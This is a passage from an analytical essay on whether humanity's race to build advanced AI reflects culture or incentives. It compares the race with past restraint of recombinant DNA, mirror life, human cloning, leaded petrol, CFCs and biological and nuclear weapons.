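Researchers could separate the effects of norms and incentives by following safety engineers who move from airlines or nuclear power stations to AI companies. If the engineers keep their cautious habits for years under the new incentives, norms have an influence of their own. If they soon behave like everyone around them, the cause could be either the incentives or their new colleagues' norms, so researchers would need to compare AI companies with similar incentives but different traditions.

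Drift has a serious weakness as an explanation of this danger, because stronger selection in the past would not necessarily have made humans more careful about building a rival. Societies that adopted powerful weapons early often conquered those that did not, so harsh competition between cultures may have favoured the habits that now lead people to race to build AI. Selection also requires that some cultures survive to replace those that fail, and human extinction would leave none.

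### Respect and stigma

Geoffrey Miller is an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico who studied neural networks early in his career. He told Shapira in *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development* that he left the subject partly because he began to doubt that it was ethical. Miller calls the rush to superintelligence "foolish and reckless and frankly evil". His academic work is about signalling, and he has argued that the AI industry depends on respect. Talented people join it because their friends and families admire the work. If the public came to see the work as shameful, he expects that recruits, investors and business partners would withdraw, possibly sooner than governments could agree on a law.

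Companies can offset some of that shame with money. If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees demanded an extra $200,000 a year for doing disreputable work, it would cost the company $1.1 billion a year, or less than 2% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. To hinder the company, stigma would therefore have to make people it could not replace refuse the work at any salary.

The public's low opinion of AI leaders has not had this effect so far. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them, yet Anthropic sold its shares easily two months later. Miller could reply that distrust is much milder than stigma, or that the opinions that count are those of colleagues and potential recruits. His own field, evolutionary psychology, is an example of what stigma can do. He describes it as highly stigmatised, with very few jobs worldwide, though it has survived.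 Tobacco companies have also found staff and made profits through decades of public disapproval.

Miller's theory predicts that a change in reputation will change behaviour even if pay and competition stay the same. Researchers could test this by counting how many graduates accept the same job offers at universities where students have come to disapprove of AI companies and at similar universities where they have not. If the numbers are the same, respect matters less than Miller thinks. If recruitment falls only where other employers also offer more money, incentives are enough to explain the fall.

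### Growth as an aim in itself

In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Dave Rollo blames the risk from AI, which he considers "the apex of growth mania", on a culture that pursues economic growth as an end in itself. Rollo works for an organisation that opposes endless growth, and he sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which he says was the first city to pass a resolution for a moratorium on AGI. He notes that humans and their livestock make up 95% of the mass of all mammals on Earth. He argues that modern societies assume growth and advanced technology are good or at worst harmless, so few people ask what either is for.

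Rollo also gives a more ordinary explanation, citing the technology critic Tristan Harris. Harris thinks companies want AGI, and not just safer, narrower systems, because replacing human workers could earn them enormous returns. This is the profit explanation again, and it would apply even in a society that had doubts about growth.

The growth critique adds something only if it shows that people pursue growth beyond the point where it benefits them. Charles Jones's calculations suggest where that point might be. With ordinary attitudes to money, growth of 10% a year justifies a one-time extinction risk of about 5%, if AI does not also lengthen lives. A government that pressed ahead with AI despite believing the risk was 20% and expecting little besides growth would fit Rollo's description. One that believed the risk was 1% would not, because it could be making a reasonable trade.

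The American public does not fit the growth critique neatly. Most adults told AP-NORC that growing the economy was a highly important aim for AI policy, but even more said this about keeping AI under human control. It would be useful to compare countries with similar wealth and technical skill but different attitudes to growth. If those that care less about growth fund the same AI projects whenever they fear falling behind, the critique explains little. The European Union is a discouraging example for Rollo. It had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause in September 2026.

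### Systems that nobody wants

In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander describes an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must kill anybody who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the arrangement, but there is no dictator to overthrow, and the first person to stop will die. Alexander uses Moloch, a god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed children, as a name for systems that make everyone worse off and that nobody can safely leave.

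The country's problem differs somewhat from a race for profit, because its citizens gain nothing from the shocks and fear only each other. If they all learned at the same time that everyone else wanted to stop, they might stop. A family makes a related mistake when each member agrees to an unpleasant trip because they think the others want to go. In both cases, an honest public statement could change what people do without changing what anyone stands to gain.

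AI developers have already made such statements. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and several company heads endorsed a slower pace in September. Most development has continued even though everyone in the industry can now see that many others are worried, so ignorance of each other's wishes was not the main obstacle.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) lists other ways for a society to stay stuck in a bad arrangement. The people who decide may gain nothing from deciding well, they may be unable to learn what somebody else already knows, or the system may be broken in several places, so that nobody can improve it alone. All of these apply to AI to some extent. Company founders would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe, legislators cannot easily tell which experts to believe, and a slowdown would need inspectors,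 a common limit and cooperation between rival countries. If a slowdown needed four independent reforms, each with an even chance of happening, its chance would be only one in 16.

Yudkowsky's account therefore predicts that correcting one incentive will often change very little, which a simple story about profit does not predict. For example, a fine for reckless development would have a limited effect if inspectors couldn't detect the recklessness. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing industries in which reformers fixed one part of a broken system with industries in which they fixed several parts together. China offers another comparison, because its government has more power to change many things at once. If its companies remain just as reckless after such changes, the many broken parts of the American system are not the whole explanation, though rivalry with the United States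 could still explain the recklessness.

### Blaming companies instead of humanity

Critics of corporate power reject the species argument because it spreads the blame over people who had no part in the decision. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" so much power over the human future. In the Vox article, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argues that self-regulation does not work. The article also reports that OpenAI publicly called for regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law.

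The polls support part of this diagnosis. If 78% of voters choose mandatory standards over no regulation and the government relies on voluntary promises, policy is closer to what the companies would accept than to what the public wants. But Trump also has his own reasons to oppose strict rules, including rivalry with China and the support of voters who share his priorities. Nearly half of those who voted for him in 2024 told Public First that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

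If corporate influence drove the AI race more than ordinary competition did, laws would follow the companies' preferences where the public disagrees, and the gap between law and public opinion would be widest where companies spend most on lobbying. Publicly owned laboratories would also be more cautious than private ones facing the same rivals. If they race just as hard, private ownership is not the main cause. Governments built nuclear weapons without a profit motive, so public ownership alone would not make AI development safe. But voters can remove a democratic government, which is an advantage over a company whose founders control 50.1% of the vote.

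### Whether culture is another name for failed coordination

An economist might reply that culture isn't needed to explain any of this. Builders respond to profits, rivals and their own beliefs, and they fail to slow down because nobody can enforce an agreement. Calling their culture reckless would then only restate the result. Roussel and colleagues also rely on incentives and beliefs when they argue that a pause becomes more attractive as fear of losing control grows. They cite a declaration in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Such concern could lead states to agree to a moratorium without any change in their values.

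The economist's reply is right in some situations and wrong in others, as the earlier examples of two competing firms show. In the stag hunt, where each firm prefers to pause if the other does, a firm should pause only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will. With the same profits and dangers, firms that were 95% confident in each other would pause, and firms that were 80% confident would race. Past dealings, shared training and reputation affect that confidence, so culture could decide the outcome.

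In the prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference, so culture can help only by changing what the firm's managers want. The stigma Miller hopes for could do this. If managers lost friends, recruits and self-respect by racing, the loss could deter them in the same way as the fine in the earlier example.

A cultural explanation is justified if groups with the same profits, rivals and information behave differently. Researchers could look for such differences among AI companies, among industries or in experiments that recruit participants from different professions. They can't make this comparison for the species as a whole, and the closest substitute is humanity's record with other dangerous technologies.

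## When societies have held back from dangerous technology

One clear case of people giving up a dangerous technology they could have built would refute the claim that humans always build whatever they can. The claim that incentives decide everything is harder to test, because in hindsight people can usually find a reason why the technology wasn't worth much. The best evidence against it would be a case where people held back even though doing so left them worse off.

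### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor feared the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop the work. Mertz dropped the experiment. Two years later another student in the laboratory helped Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer clone animal genes in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Cohen and Boyer got the patents, which eventually earned about $255 million in licence fees, while Mertz's contribution went unrecognised.

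In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking the whole field to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers, officials and journalists present, and agreed to resume the experiments under strict rules. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

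The biologists also had selfish reasons for caution. Berg recalled a fear that public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology, as *Trust in Science* notes. A short pause they controlled was better for them than a long one imposed by politicians. Their restraint also weakened as more money was at stake. Stanford filed for its patent in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi adds that researchers racing to clone the insulin gene broke the new safety rules. Berg doubted that another Asilomar would work for disputes involving economic self-interest.

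Biologists have since tried to stop a technology before it exists. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" molecules and their DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without predators to check it. The 38 scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Adamala had previously worked towards making mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

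The response was quick. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers endorsed their position after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Germany's biological safety commission supported the recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

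In July the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. There is also no binding global ban, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

Giving up mirror life has required fairly little sacrifice so far. Adamala and colleagues thought that it was at least a decade away and that chemists could make the useful mirror molecules without it. Still, *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes earlier hopes for a separate industrial biology that ordinary germs could not infect. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the European Union, the United States and China all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. Restraint will be harder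 if someone becomes able to build a mirror cell. Scientists already disagree about which steps towards one to forbid, because many of the same techniques are useful in medicine.

### Human cloning

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned reproductive cloning of humans, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34. The United States has never passed a federal ban. In 2018 Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned two monkeys, which suggested that human cloning might be feasible too, but nobody has produced a verified human clone.

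Incentives explain much of the restraint on human cloning. Few people want a clone, and most who want a child can use other fertility treatments. The attempt would also be dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor with a similar failure rate in humans would face ruin. But a rich eccentric could have paid for an attempt at any time in the past 25 years, so disgust and the threat of disgrace probably mattered too.

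In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most of his field opposed doing so. This is much what the unilateralist's curse would predict, since when many people can each act alone, one may go ahead even if most of the others object. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and no wave of imitators followed. A norm can therefore survive a violation if the violation is not itself a catastrophe.

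### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped develop both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damaged the ozone layer. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The next year five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while the US Surgeon General consulted experts. In January 1926 the experts reported no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

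A pause helps only if people use it to find out how dangerous the technology is. Leaded petrol went through an alarm, a voluntary pause, a meeting of experts and a restart, much as genetic research did around the Asilomar meeting half a century later. The biologists' fears turned out to be exaggerated, but leaded petrol poisoned people for almost a hundred years. The committee that reviewed it had studied drivers and garage workers for only a few months, which was too short to detect slow damage, and the industry then paid for most of the research for decades.

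Lead stayed in petrol because it was profitable, even though refiners had alternatives. Alcohol also prevented engine knocking, but it offered the companies no comparable patent. American sales of leaded petrol began to fall in the 1970s, when new cars came with catalytic converters, which lead destroys. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. The UN Environment Programme estimated that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

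Governments acted faster on CFCs. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases could destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop. Every UN member has joined, and production of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 99%.

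The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals worked partly because it changed incentives. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted controls but came to support international limits in 1986, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. Cheating was also detectable. In 2018 scientists measured an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

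### Biological and nuclear weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

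No company profited from this, but fear of a rival still played a part. Some Soviet officials said later that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty had no inspections that might have reassured them, and it still has none, partly because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) nevertheless calls the treaty a remarkable achievement. It has 188 parties, and in its first 50 years there was no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological weapon. But such weapons are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, so the treaty may deserve only part of the credit.

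Nuclear weapons are a mixed case. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not, and later work at the Los Alamos laboratory supported his result. Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, recalled that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe said there had never been a real possibility of ignition. Altman once gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI, which is more than 6,000 times the limit Compton recalled.

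The physicists had an advantage over AI developers because they could calculate the danger from known laws. Even so, a hydrogen bomb exploded in 1954 with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

The wartime project also tested the replacement argument. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. Almost everyone else stayed. They kept working even after Germany's surrender removed the original justification for the project, and they tested the first bomb ten weeks later, in July 1945. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, as did the attraction of a "technically sweet" problem, which Oppenheimer later described.

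In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a warning that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The 2026 proposals to pace AI while preserving an American lead have the same problem.

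Later efforts did better. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, after years of public alarm about fallout. That year Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that between 31 and 38 countries started or considered a weapons programme, and that most abandoned it. The world's stockpile has also fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Countries could therefore still hold back after the technology existed, although those with large arsenals kept enough weapons to destroy each other.

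### Frontier AI beside the other cases

The entries in this table are rough judgements about the time when people had to decide.

| Case | Private profit | Military value | Capable actors | Ease of checking | Substitutes | Visible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small, then large | Possible | A small field | Moderate, among colleagues | Safer methods | None | Short pause, then rules |
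| Human cloning | Small | Almost none | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Fertility treatment | Failed animal births | No verified clone |
| CFCs | Moderate | Small | Chemical companies | Easy, from air samples | Available within years | Ozone hole | Almost complete phase-out |
| Mirror life | Small so far | Small | None yet | Hard | Other ways to make the molecules | None | Known work stopped, no global ban |
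| Soviet biological weapons | None | High, to planners | Many states | Very hard | Nuclear weapons | Hidden | Secret expansion |
| Leaded petrol | Large | Some, in aircraft fuel | Large refiners | Easy | Alcohol, better refining | Slow and easy to miss | Sold for almost a century |
| Nuclear weapons | Small | Very high | Few, then dozens | Moderate | Alliances, other weapons | Two destroyed cities, fallout | Built, then limited |
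| Frontier AI in 2026 | Very large | High | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Moderate for data centres, hard for research | Narrower AI for some uses | Hacks, but no catastrophe | Voluntary promises, no speed limit |

AI offers both the kind of profits that kept leaded petrol on sale and the kind of military value that led states to build nuclear weapons. No technology that societies clearly succeeded in restraining had both. AI companies also earn money at every step towards more powerful systems, whereas an unfinished atomic bomb is worthless. Maas lists a long development period without profitable uses as one of the features that helped people abandon past technologies, and considers it weak or absent for AI.

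The small number of capable companies is more encouraging. Frontier AI also depends on advanced chips that very few factories can make, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers it feasible to monitor the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system in which governments track chip production and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. This is more like controlling uranium than controlling germs.

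Better algorithms can produce the same capabilities with fewer chips, so the proposed agreement would also restrict research, which is much harder to observe than chips. Inspectors would also have to watch small clusters if these could run catastrophically dangerous models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which considers a pause between the United States and China, adds that such an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to the other's secret progress. A country that detected cheating on CFCs had years to respond, but one that detected cheating on an AI agreement might have much less time.

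### Grace's argument that restraint is ordinary

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, thinks people greatly overestimate how hard it is to hold technology back. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she points out that people never pursue most of the technologies they could, and that caution or ethics has slowed many valuable ones, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

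Grace also argues that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay shows that a strong incentive does not make a technology inevitable.

Grace also argues that AI that would probably destroy its makers is worth less than nothing to them, so people who understood the danger would no more need a treaty against building it than one against eating sand. This is right if the danger is obvious and large. It doesn't apply to a founder who thinks a rival will build the system anyway, or who sees a 5% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of enormous wealth. Grace accepts that some builders may find a dangerous system worthwhile, and offers her list of valuable technologies as evidence that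 restraint can still work.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three of these technologies more closely. Geoengineering to limit global warming could cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has held back even small experiments. Safety rules made American nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner, but medical ethics kept companies from doing it.

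These cases suggest how societies can hold back from a technology despite its large benefits. Regulators get blamed for approving a harmful product but rarely for blocking a useful one, so they have a reason to be cautious even when everyone else wants to proceed. AI companies in the United States still mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough. Giving that decision to someone who doesn't profit from it would copy one of the methods that worked.

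The same cases also show the danger of restraint for its own sake. Slower vaccines and fewer nuclear power stations have probably led to many deaths. People can be too cautious about one technology and reckless about another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they build everything they can.

### Small profits and short pauses

AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is that it is unclear who would have gained. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions of dollars to humanity, but a company that did it could not charge everyone who benefited. A vaccine maker might not have earned more by saving thousands of lives a month earlier. Any one decision-maker may therefore have had far less to gain than society as a whole. AI developers, by contrast, can keep much of the profit.

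This objection weakens the comparison with AI but does not invalidate it. Switching from coal to nuclear power could have saved the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and some of that money would have gone to identifiable companies and customers. Germany and Italy also gave up nuclear power stations that they knew how to build and run. Public opposition can stop a technology despite large private gains, though no case on Grace's list involves a company whose quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year.

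Critics can also object that some of these precedents were only temporary pauses. The pause on the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months before the Asilomar meeting, and its organisers always intended to resume. The makers of leaded petrol paused for less than a year. Asilomar is a useful precedent for asking AI developers to wait for better safety research, since that requires only a temporary pause. Never building a rival to humanity would require restraint that lasts for decades, even as computers get cheaper and new competitors appear. Human cloning is a better precedent for that, but it was never very profitable.

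Long restraint can also end suddenly. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as almost taboo until the editor of a leading journal raised it publicly in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold, according to AI Impacts. A taboo is easier to establish while a field is small, and AI already has many thousands of researchers whose careers depend on it.

Partial success may also be worth less for AI. If a country builds half as many nuclear power stations, it produces about half as much waste. But suppose ten AI projects each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Stopping nine of them lowers the total risk only from 99.9% to 50%. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore draws on past binding agreements with inspections, and argues that voluntary promises will not be enough for frontier AI.

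### What chosen cases can show

These cases are not a random sample. Grace and AI Impacts looked for examples of restraint, and the failures here are famous because they did so much harm. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation. But nobody knows how many technologies were similarly tempting, so we can't tell from this count how often people held back. 160 cases would be most of 200 tempting technologies, but a tiny fraction of 10,000.

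Counts of past restraint can be too low or too high. Maas argues that people undercount restraint, because an unbuilt weapon leaves little trace and historians may wrongly assume that it would never have worked. A case may also look like restraint when the technology was just too expensive or useless. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons only as plausible cases that its researchers had not investigated. No past case can include human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it.

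Although this collection of cases is biased, it shows that humans do not always build what they can, so the bluntest form of the species explanation is false. Asilomar and mirror life are also evidence against a milder form, that people act only after a disaster, because in both cases scientists stopped before anyone was hurt. They also weaken the idea that curiosity is irresistible. For mirror life, Adamala and some of her colleagues gave up a scientific goal they had held for years.

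The evidence better supports the claim that incentives decide whether societies hold back. Restraint lasted longest where profits were small or a substitute was available, and it was harder to maintain where companies or armies had a lot to gain. But individuals with similar incentives can choose differently. Mertz dropped a promising experiment when her rivals did not, and Rotblat left the bomb project while colleagues with the same information stayed.

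In the 1970s, American biologists were arguing publicly about whether it was safe to put new genes into bacteria, while Soviet biologists were secretly beginning to use the same techniques to make deadlier germs. The Soviet scientists worked for a military that feared its rival and punished open dissent, so the contrast cannot separate culture from incentives. It does suggest that the choice to hold back or go ahead depended heavily on who controlled the research and who was allowed to object.
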